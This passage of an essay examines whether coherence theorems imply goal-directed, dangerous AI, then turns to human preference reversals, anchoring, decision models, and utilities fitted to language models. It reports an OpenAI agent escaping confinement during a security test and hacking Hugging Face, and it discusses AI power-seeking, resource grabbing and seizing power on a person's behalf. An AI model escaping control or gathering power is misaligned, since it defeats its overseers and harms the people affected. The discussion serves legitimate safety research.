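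The formula needs a small change when an agent's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the first step and to hum if it is ever still running after that. Following the policy earns a total of 1. Leaving the switch alone and then humming for nine steps earns 9, so the policy isn't optimal. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that keeping utility at 0 forever after any deviation solves this, because leaving the switch alone then earns nothing.

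Shah applied the construction to a robot that only twitches, as if a random number generator controlled its motors. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have reasons to guard its power supply and to stop people from dismantling it, but this robot does neither. If it breaks down on Thursday, the function that fits it assigns the highest utility to breaking down on Thursday. The robot maximises expected utility perfectly, but its behaviour isn't goal-directed, meaning that it doesn't seem aimed at any result. Shah concluded that the coherence argument can't show that advanced AI will have goals, and so can't by itself show that advanced AI will be dangerous.

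Bales accounts for the circular swaps of the simplest money pump in a similar way, by saying that the person may have wanted a different item at each step and been glad to pay each time. Bales concludes that even if both premises of the coherence argument were true, we would learn nothing about what an AI system will do by finding out that it behaves as if maximising expected utility.

Shah suggests treating von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way to compress a description of an agent's choices. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so without any axioms we would need a list of 45 choices. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. If they obey all four axioms, ten numbers also determine every choice among the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. But the description is shorter only if the same outcomes recur. An agent that chooses between two acts at each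 of twenty steps has more than a million possible histories, and only one of them will occur. We have to write down the agent's whole policy before we can write down Shah's function, so the function does not shorten the description.

When outcomes are described coarsely, for example as apples or sums of money, the axioms rule out some behaviour, and people often violate them. But any observed behaviour fits the axioms if outcomes are described in enough detail, and the axioms then yield no predictions.

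### Is there a description in between?

In 2019 Ngo looked for a way of describing outcomes that would give content to the claim that highly optimised agents will look coherent. Defining preferences over whole histories fails, for the reason Shah gave. Ngo then tried defining them over states of the world at a single moment. On this definition, a traveller who pays to go round in a circle, as in Omohundro's taxi example, seems incoherent. But the definition rules out some sensible goals. For example, a writer may want a book to have at least one reader every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any single moment may not contain enough evidence to show whether that has happened.

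Even preferences over momentary states are hard to show to be inconsistent. The traveller comes home older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories, so the final state differs from the first. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. And if we don't know what an agent believes, we can usually find some strange set of beliefs that makes its actions sensible. We can exclude such cases by requiring that the agent have reasonable beliefs, that it not be too indifferent, and that states count as different only if they differ in ways people find important. Ngo objects that these conditions are vague and that the theorems don't supply them.

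Dai proposed a more principled way to group histories, which is to treat two of them as the same outcome if no optimising process in our world, such as a developer or natural selection, is likely to favour one over the other. Nobody cares whether a robot twitches in one random sequence or another, so both sequences count as the same outcome, and no utility function can value the one that occurred above the other. This gives the axioms content. Ngo replied that the content now comes from facts about which goals people and selection processes have, and that coherence adds little to those facts. That seems right, though it is an objection only to someone who hoped to do without such facts.

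### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but thinks it proves less than people suppose. The construction shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

The argument depends on agents having internal preferences that are separate from their behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying sitting there. The second is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees where to go.

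A machine can have a similar conflict. Suppose an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. We could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the program prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change how it weighs them, and its behaviour will change too.

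Grace expects such changes to leave an agent close to where it began but less wasteful. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses to trade fifteen will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades. Because waste makes any goal harder to achieve, the reformed agent will usually look more goal-directed, and few agents would turn themselves into twitching robots.

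This answers the objection that coherence makes no difference to behaviour, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions under which an agent would make itself coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, and the prospect of that loss must motivate it to become coherent. People only partly meet these conditions, and Grace notes that they still make Allais's choices.

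The pressure can also come from the preferences of a system's owner. An AI that consistently values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days has no internal conflict. But if its owner would never pay $13 for one, the owner loses out when the AI does so on a Tuesday, and has a reason to retrain it. Grace's argument works best for systems that already have something like goals, and does little to establish whether a system will have any.

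### When the description is worth using

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. It is usually quicker to predict a chess program's move by asking what would help it win than by working through its code by hand. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot very well. A program that models the whole world and then picks whatever act the robot's utility function favours would be longer and no more accurate.

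The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference is never more than a fixed amount. How difficult a prediction is depends on who is making it. Shah objected to this because many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, and they shouldn't conclude from this that the laptops might take over the world. One reader replied that a mouse is goal-directed without being dangerous, and that danger should grow with the power of the optimiser that the best model describes.

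Fernandez's test rules out Shah's trivial functions, because they never help with prediction. It is less useful for forecasting. Another reader pointed out that to find out whether a proposed AI system passes the test, we would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with how various maximisers behave. By then we could check whether it does anything dangerous.

### What training selects for

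Yudkowsky thinks that Shah's objection misses the original argument, which was about the agents that training and evolution actually produce. The dispute resumed in the second half of 2026. Yudkowsky's comment mentions the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI said that one of its agents had escaped confinement during a security test and hacked into Hugging Face (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

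Yudkowsky argues that most reinforcement learning grades an agent on what happens later. Strategies that go in circles get worse grades, so training removes them, much as evolution removes animals that waste energy. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would remove that preference too. On this view, the Hugging Face agent succeeded because training had made it consistent enough to carry out a long plan.

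The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that the argument for danger has two parts:

1. Future outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason that has to be filled in.
2. If outcomes are what matter to an agent, and it is competent enough, it will tend to do dangerous things such as gathering power.

Byrnes reads Shah as saying that the second part is no use without the first. An agent could strongly desire to avoid all planning and act at random, and satisfying that desire very competently would not be dangerous. Byrnes agrees that training can supply the first part. He mentions reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example by running tests on code a model has written. He expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but says that no theorem guarantees this and that the exceptions may matter for making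 AI safe.

Byrnes's example of an exception is a classroom of unruly pupils running a pretend stock market. They want the prices on the screen to show funny numbers, such as 69 or 666, and don't care about ending up with a lot of fake money. The market will be full of easy opportunities for profit that nobody takes, and the pupils will get exactly what they want. Another participant answered that such pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who trade coherently. That is a good point about most real markets, where some traders want money and the successful ones gain influence, but it doesn't apply to Byrnes's classroom, where nobody is trying to profit.

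Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive as a prediction about systems trained on long tasks with graded results. It depends on how developers train them, though, and covers only preferences that affect the grade. A model that wastes steps while repairing software may lose reward, but an odd preference that never changes the test results will survive training. Developers can also score a model on whether each step is acceptable, and a useful system could then care about how it acts as well as what it achieves.

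### Restrictions that restore content

Bales concludes that an expected-utility model is informative only if we limit the utility functions an AI might have, and that choosing those limits requires real knowledge about AI. People have proposed three main limits.

The first limit is to allow only simple utility functions. A function that rewards one irregular sequence of twitches is about as long as a list of the twitches, so a preference for simplicity excludes it. One argument for this limit is physical, since a policy that assigned an unrelated act to every possible series of 300 yes-or-no observations would need a table with about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But simplicity doesn't guarantee goals, because a robot that always chooses the option labelled "A" also has a very short utility function. Simple functions lead to goal-directed behaviour only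 if one also assumes that training favours simple descriptions of results in the world over simple rules for acting.

The second limit allows only utility functions of future states, which excludes rewards for the acts themselves. The alignment researcher Alex Turner proved that optimal agents under this limit tend to choose paths that leave them more options. Suppose one path leads to a single final state, another leads to a choice of three, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four states is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal agent takes the path with more options three times out of four. Turner's theorems extend this to larger environments for agents that care enough about the distant future. The theorems assume that the agent's rewards resemble random draws, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately.

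Limiting utility to final states also excludes some goals that people may want AI to have. The discussion under Byrnes's post *Foom and Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard* gives the example of an AI that wants a particular person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to imprison the person somewhere safe, seize all the power it can, and hand it over later. An AI that wants the person to keep power continuously would presumably let that person correct it throughout. Both preferences are about the world rather than the AI's own acts, but the second also depends on what happens before the final state.

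The third limit concerns resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, two researchers who formalised Omohundro's ideas, proved roughly that if extra resources let an agent achieve strictly more utility, every optimal strategy will use them. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will therefore strip it of materials if they help the agent get more of what it wants elsewhere. The theorem does not apply to the twitching robot, which gains nothing from resources, and it does not apply straightforwardly to an agent that cares about the people living in the region. Anyone who uses it to predict what an AI will do must therefore show that more resources would serve the AI's goals.

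### Measuring goal-directedness

Fernandez's idea is that goals should help with prediction, and we can also measure how much they help. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better we can predict an agent's acts by assuming that it pursues a given utility function with some degree of reliability than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can smell which of two boxes contains cheese, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either.

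| What the mouse does | Score for seeking cheese, in bits |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | about 0.28 |
| Always goes left | 0 |

The last mouse is completely predictable, but knowing about the cheese doesn't help to predict it. If we instead score it against a function that rewards going left, it gets the full 1 bit. Any fixed policy would score equally well against Shah's function. So the measure is informative only if the researcher first limits which utility functions are allowed, for instance to those that depend on where the cheese ends up. In small grid worlds, MacDermott and colleagues found that scores fell as they made an agent act at random more often and as they made its goal easier to reach by chance.

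With language models, researchers can avoid the problem by supplying the goal themselves. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities on a given task. They tested each model on the parts of a task, used the results to estimate how well it could do the whole task, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most models did worse than estimated, and motivational prompts helped only moderately. This method separates lack of effort from lack of ability, but it can't reveal a goal the model has that the experimenter hasn't thought of.

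*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) measured how consistent models' failures are by running them repeatedly on the same tasks and calculating what share of the error came from random variation between attempts. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and one whose errors average out scores 1. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more their failures varied, and in several experiments larger models were less consistent than smaller ones. This counts against assuming that more capable systems automatically become consistent maximisers. However, a low score doesn't prove that a model has a hidden goal, because learning a false fact can also make it repeat a mistake.

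## How people actually choose

Some utility function fits whatever a person does, just as one fits the twitching robot. We would learn more if we found that people use something like one internally, assigning a value to each outcome and choosing the option with the highest average value. That would support the realist reading and help us predict choices that people haven't yet faced.

### Looking for something good enough

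In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, listed what a person would need in order to maximise. They would have to know the possible outcomes of every option, attach a value to each, rank them all consistently, and usually know their probabilities too. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity, though he couldn't rule out that they do it unconsciously. He proposed a simpler procedure, which economists now call satisficing:

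1. Divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, using a cutoff called the aspiration level.
2. Examine the options one at a time, looking for one whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.
3. Take the first such option and stop looking.
4. If none turns up, lower the cutoff or search for options not yet considered. If satisfactory options are easy to find, raise the cutoff.

Simon's example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, and the seller would obviously rather have $25,000. But offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to answer the first before seeing the second.

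Simon also worked out the best cutoff. On any day, it equals the average price the seller would get by refusing that day's offers and using the best cutoffs from then on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. Waiting until the third day brings $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept $15,000 or more. Waiting until the second day therefore brings about $16,667 on average, so on the first day the seller should accept only $20,000. This calculation is easy only because we assumed the odds of every future offer. A seller who doesn't know them can start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust.

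In chess, there are too many possibilities to consider them all. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from a typical middle-game position can go in about 10²⁴ ways. In each of two positions he tried, he could consider fewer than 100 of them by looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position. Evaluating even a single outcome can be too hard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who prefers road networks that allow a round trip of all the towns below a certain cost. Checking whether a network does so is a version of the travelling salesperson problem, and no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The person could therefore have this preference but be unable to tell which of two networks satisfies it.

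Satisficing also works without a common scale. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a cutoff for each and take the first job that passes all three, without deciding how much sunshine is worth in dollars. Their choice then depends on the order in which they read the advertisements. A utility function that rates all satisfactory jobs equally would allow this, but it would also imply that the person doesn't care which one they get. But if offered two satisfactory jobs that differed only in salary, the same person would probably take the better-paid one.

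### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A satisficer might have clear preferences but stop searching before finding the option that best satisfies them. Experiments also suggest that people's preferences themselves depend on how someone asks about them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot that had about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 set a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

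The first experiment involved no real gambling. The second was also hypothetical, but it used more varied bets and asked for buying prices. In the third, 14 students played the bets for money after long individual instructions, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before asking for a final one.

| Experiment | Choices that favoured the safe bet | Prices that favoured the safe bet |
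|---|---|---|
| First (selling prices, imaginary) | 51% | 12% |
| Second (buying prices, imaginary) | 53% | 39% |
| Third (selling prices, real money) | 57% | 30% |

Simple mistakes don't explain this pattern well. Suppose each student had one real preference about each pair, and misreported it at some fixed rate below one half in each task. Then most choices and most prices would favour whichever kind of bet was really preferred more often. In all three experiments, however, the choices leaned one way and the prices the other. Students also don't seem to have chosen at random in the first experiment, although their choices were almost evenly split. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and the ratings were just as high when their preferences reversed.

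Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. The second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs, the more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but that difference was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). Potential losses affected choices but had no such effect on prices. Eye-tracking has since shown that people look more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when bidding.

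These reversals leave people open to a money pump. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had three times in a row chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the first bet at 400 each time, and the second at 500, 650 and 550. If he was willing to buy at these prices as well as sell, someone could sell him the second bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the first, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer and with no bet.

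Preference reversals also occur outside the laboratory. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with changes to the method, including real incentives, and the reversals persisted. *Preference Reversals* (2010) reports that incentives changed the overall rate of reversals very little in the early studies that introduced them.

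Experience in a market can make more difference. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether had people bid in auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth, people were no more likely to reverse in the predicted direction than in the other. The fifth round gave a different result when people priced bets individually. Collins and James (2015) argue that reversals come from a combination of how people respond and randomness in their choices, so errors may account for some of them. But if someone's bids become consistent after five auctions, we still don't know whether they have discovered what they wanted all along or settled on an answer.

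### Consistent prices from arbitrary numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed that people's answers can be consistent with one another even when they started from something irrelevant. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

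| Last two digits of social security number | Average price for a cordless keyboard | Average price for a rare wine |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $16.09 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $37.55 |

Psychologists call this anchoring. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one, so they seemed to know which product they liked more but not how much they liked either.

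Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay something between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. Her social security number ends in 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine. Her range doesn't settle the answer, but she has to give one, and for some reason she says yes. To be consistent, she must then value the rare wine above $25. If she remembers her earlier answers and respects transitivity, she may never contradict herself, and an economist could fit a utility function to all her choices, even though that function would partly reflect her social security number.

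In a second experiment, 132 people set prices for enduring an unpleasant noise. They had just heard 30 seconds of it, so they knew exactly what they were pricing, and it had no market price they could look up. Before naming any prices, some considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. The first group then asked for 40 cents on average, and the second for 60.

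Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, compared the product experiment with two close replications. A Swedish one with 116 students found the effect for five of six products, but an American one with 78 students found it for none. Another team failed to reproduce the effect with the noise, and experiments in ordinary shopping settings have found weak effects or none. Yoon and colleagues' own studies found strong effects on prices, near the middle of earlier results. They found that neither the source of the number (a social security card or a random generator) nor the setting (a classroom or a laboratory) explained the differences between studies. The effect depended on how much the anchors overlapped with prices people might plausibly pay, which fits the idea of a range.

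Anchoring in general is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds that people's judgements differ by about 0.8 standard deviations between high and low anchors, and that the effect stays large after correction for unpublished failures. But most anchoring research concerns judgements of fact, such as the length of a river. In one large sample, a price that people could see was random had no effect on how much they valued a bottle of wine. It seems safe to conclude that many people have no exact price in mind for an unfamiliar product, but the effect of an arbitrary number on their valuations varies a lot, for reasons nobody fully understands.

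### A decision that unfolds over time

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala grants that an extremely complex utility function could model a person's preferences, but doubts that it would be the most useful model. Standard utility theory doesn't account for deliberation, in which people hesitate, change their minds and take longer over some decisions than others. Sotala describes an alternative that does, decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It starts from expected utility and changes one assumption at a time.

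Suppose act A pays 200 if one event happens and −200 if another does, while act B pays −500 if the first happens and 500 if the second does. If the first event has a 60% probability, A has an expected utility of 40 and B has −100, so a maximiser always picks A. In decision field theory, a person's attention moves between the two events. A looks better by 700 while they think about the first, and B looks better by 700 while they think about the second. They keep a running tally of these impressions and choose an option when the tally in its favour reaches a threshold.

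If each moment of attention has a 60% chance of falling on the first event, whatever came before, we can calculate how often the person chooses A.

| Threshold (lead one act needs, in moments of attention) | Chance of choosing A | Average moments of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 |
| 10 | 98% | 48 |

The same person with the same values will sometimes choose A and sometimes B. Their choices will vary less when the decision is important enough to justify a high threshold.

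Next, the theory lets past experience give one option a head start. If the tally begins two moments in favour of B, the person chooses A only 37% of the time with a threshold of 3, but 96% of the time with a threshold of 10. This is why people in a hurry tend to stay with what they already do. A further stage lets early or late impressions count for more. Another gives consequences more weight as the person gets closer to acting, and the weight of punishments grows faster than that of rewards. Someone who was at first keen to move abroad may therefore hesitate in the week they have to sign the lease.

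Sotala had learned of the theory only two days before writing the post and didn't vouch for it. The theory also keeps more of the standard framework than the post's title suggests. The payoffs still have fixed values, the probabilities become shares of attention, and a person who thinks for long enough nearly always picks the option with the higher expected utility. The theory replaces maximising, but it can't by itself explain where the 200 and the 500 come from, or why a social security number would change them. Sotala similarly notes that people's values for the same outcome change over time, while this version of the theory assumes they don't.

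### Value signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for these values directly. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recording single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey takes one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. Some of the neurons fired according to how much the chosen juice was worth on this scale, whichever juice it was and wherever it appeared on the screen. This looks very much like a common currency for comparing different goods.

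Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not compute economic values. An animal can learn which action to take in each situation by becoming more likely to repeat whatever went well, without storing a value for any option. Neurons that fire more for better options might be responding to something that usually accompanies value, such as how much attention the option attracts, rather than to value itself.

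Padoa-Schioppa's group had reported stronger evidence in 2020. Weak electrical stimulation of this region shifted monkeys' choices as if it had raised the value of one of the offers, and stronger stimulation made their choices more erratic. This makes it unlikely that activity there is only a by-product. Still, these were trained monkeys choosing between juices over and over, and a common scale would be especially useful and easy to learn in that situation. The recordings are good evidence that a brain can represent value for a small set of familiar goods, but much weaker evidence that a person's brain contains a number for emigrating, or for a world with trees in two hundred years.

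### Two defences of utility

The as-if reading doesn't require the brain to represent utility as a number. One of Sotala's readers argued that a model should be judged by its predictions, and that economists predict a great deal by assuming that people do a reasonable job of pursuing fairly simple goals. For example, they predict that people will buy less of something when its price rises. Sotala agreed that utility functions can be useful simplified models in some situations.

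This example supports the defence less than it seems to, because people who maximise nothing would also buy less. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who observed in 1962 that consumers who choose at random from what they can afford will still buy less of something when its price rises. Suppose shoppers with $12 each spend a random share of it on apples. They spend $6 on average, which buys six apples at $1 each but only three at $2. Economists can therefore predict the direction of the change without knowing whether anyone has a utility function. To support utility maximisation specifically, they need correct predictions that would be wrong if people shopped at random.

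In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out resource-rational analysis, which treats people's rules of thumb as the best use of limited time and brainpower. On this view, a person maximises the expected utility of the result minus the utility lost to the time and effort of thinking.

For example, in the decision between A and B, choosing A is worth 140 more than choosing B on average. Suppose each moment of thought subtracts 1 from the gain. With a threshold of 5, a person gains an average of about 124 over always choosing B and loses about 19 to thinking, for a net gain of 105. No other threshold does better. A person who thought for longer would choose A more often but end up worse off. If each moment of thought subtracts 5, the best threshold is 1, so the person should act on their first impression and will choose B 40% of the time.

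Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling human decisions. It can explain habits as a way to avoid the effort of planning, and it suggests new errors to test for instead of just listing known ones. But researchers need some independent measure of the effort a decision takes, such as the time people spend on it. If they can assume any amount of effort they like, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal, much as Shah could by choosing any utility function.

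The approach also fits some of the experiments better than others. It can explain why someone who starts from an arbitrary price stops adjusting once the price seems acceptable. But it compares a decision's result with what the person really wants, so it assumes they want something definite. If the student's true value for the ordinary wine is no more exact than "between $5 and $30", she has no correct price to approach by thinking harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that most resource-rational models still represent preferences with a utility function, and cite experiments in which people's preferences appear incomplete.

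### Consequences for ethics

Qiaochu Yuan's *Against utility functions* (2014) proposes that people stop talking about utility functions when discussing human ethics. Yuan worries that some people think they know their own utility function and draw bizarre conclusions about what they ought to do, or even act on those conclusions. Yuan also thinks von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that agents know probabilities and utilities exactly, can calculate in time to act, and make a single plan for their whole future.

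A reader replied, correctly, that the theorem doesn't assume any of this. Yuan's objections apply instead to using a utility function as a method for making decisions. Another reader pointed out that making one plan at the start is mathematically equivalent to planning along the way, provided the plan covers everything the agent might learn. This doesn't help a person much, because each yes-or-no question they might learn the answer to roughly doubles the number of situations the plan has to cover.

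Other readers defended expected utility as an ideal, because without it we may be unable to say what perfectly rational action is. One of them still accepted Yuan's practical point, arguing that having the wrong values is often worse than being irrational, so people shouldn't try to act as if they had a utility function until they know how to work out one that isn't wrong. This seems like good advice, because a person who writes down a simple function and follows it consistently is treating a guess as a measurement, and the anchoring experiments show how arbitrary such a guess can be.

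The discussion also shows that consistency alone is hard to use as a guide to living well. One reader described a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. His preferences look circular, but so do those of someone who wants to sleep at night and get up in the morning. Another reader suggested asking the man whether he is happy with the pattern. He may want both intimacy and freedom all along, and notice only the one he lacks. If so, he would need a way to have more of both, and forcing him to be consistent by keeping him single or in his current relationship wouldn't help.

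### Consequences for AI trained on human choices

Many methods for training AI assume that people choose the option with higher utility more often than not, and that their mistakes are random. Lichtenstein and Slovic's results don't fit this assumption. A system trained only on choices between their bets would infer that people slightly prefer the safe ones, while one trained only on prices would infer that they prefer the long shots. More data of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty in each system's estimate.

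Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating preferences as basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. An example of such a decision is whether to leave a democratic country, where one risks severe poverty, for a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

1. Evaluate: the person judges each country separately by each value that matters, here freedom and security.
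2. Commensurate: they weigh these judgements against each other as far as they can in this situation. They may find no answer, in which case the two countries remain unranked.
3. Decide: they use some procedure to choose an act, given whatever ranking they have.

People don't go through all three stages every time, since habits can store the results. A defender of utility functions could treat freedom and security as weighted inputs to one function, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this assumes people can always weigh their values against each other, and that it treats complicated judgements as simple measurements. Judging whether an act was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that utility functions have the advantage of being compact, and that any practical replacement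 has to be compact too.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. Developers then wouldn't have to find a complete utility function for each person, but there would still be trade-offs. For example, if the standards ask an assistant to be both helpful and honest, people still need to decide what it should do when it can't be both. The people negotiating may also give different answers depending on how the question is framed, as they do with bets, so developers would need to ask in several ways and check whether the answers agree.

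## Utility functions fitted to language models

Language models are convenient subjects for the experiments that psychologists run on people, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a separate conversation. The model has no record of its earlier answers, so it can't stay consistent by remembering them, as the students who priced wine and keyboards could.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They concluded that the larger ones have coherent values that nobody deliberately gave them. Later studies have tested how well that conclusion holds when the questions change.

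### Turning choices into numbers

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They show a model two of these as options A and B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and require a one-letter answer. They ask about a pair several times, in both orders, and record how often the model chooses each outcome.

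They turn these frequencies into utilities with a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies randomly from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices.

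Suppose a model chooses a cleaner river over a new library in 84% of trials, and the library over a parrot in 69%. If every variance is 0.5, the square root of the sum of two variances is 1. The first gap in utility is then about 1, because Φ(1) = 0.84, and the second is about 0.5, because Φ(0.5) = 0.69. If the parrot's utility is set at 0, the library's is 0.5 and the river's is 1.5. The fit predicts that the model will choose the river over the parrot, a pair it has not yet been shown, in 93% of trials, because Φ(1.5) = 0.93.

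The researchers check such predictions on pairs they held back. A prediction counts as correct if the model chooses the predicted outcome more often than the other, so the score is the same whether the model chooses the river over the parrot in 55% of trials or in 93%. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that one ranking fits the choices, but weak evidence about the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

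The gaps between utilities also mean something different here, because Thurstone's method estimates them from how often the model changes its answer, not from choices between gambles as with the traveller choosing between holidays. If a model always chose the river over the library and the library over the parrot, its answers would give the order of the three but not the distances between them. If a model always picked whichever outcome was labelled A, it would choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swapped the order, so the method would treat it as indifferent between all the outcomes.

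### What improves with scale

Accuracy on the held-back pairs rose steadily with model size. In the largest models, the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes form a cycle fell below 1%. On the as-if reading this is a substantial result, because 500 means and 500 variances summarise choices across 124,750 possible pairs.

Larger models also answered more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a form of completeness. But the prompt allows only A or B, with no option for a preferential gap, so decisive answers don't rule one out.

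Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the numbers work as utilities for gambles by adding lotteries to the list of outcomes. In the example above, a lottery that gives a one-in-three chance of the river and otherwise the parrot should be worth as much as the library, because 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5. They compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, and the difference was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when the prompt left the odds unstated, as with the result of a future election. This is their best evidence for utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, although the match is approximate.

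The models also answered open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted function therefore helps predict answers in a new format, but its predictions are often wrong.

### Exchange rates and the setting of the question

Some of the fitted values are disturbing. For outcomes of the form "N lives saved in this country", Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b. Suppose two countries have the same a but different values of b. One life in the second country is then worth N lives in the first when a·ln(N) + b₁ = b₂, which gives

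N = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a).

This kind of calculation implies that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The exponential turns small differences in fitted utility into large ratios. If a is 1, a difference of 2.3 makes the rate ten to one, and a difference of 1.4 makes it four to one.

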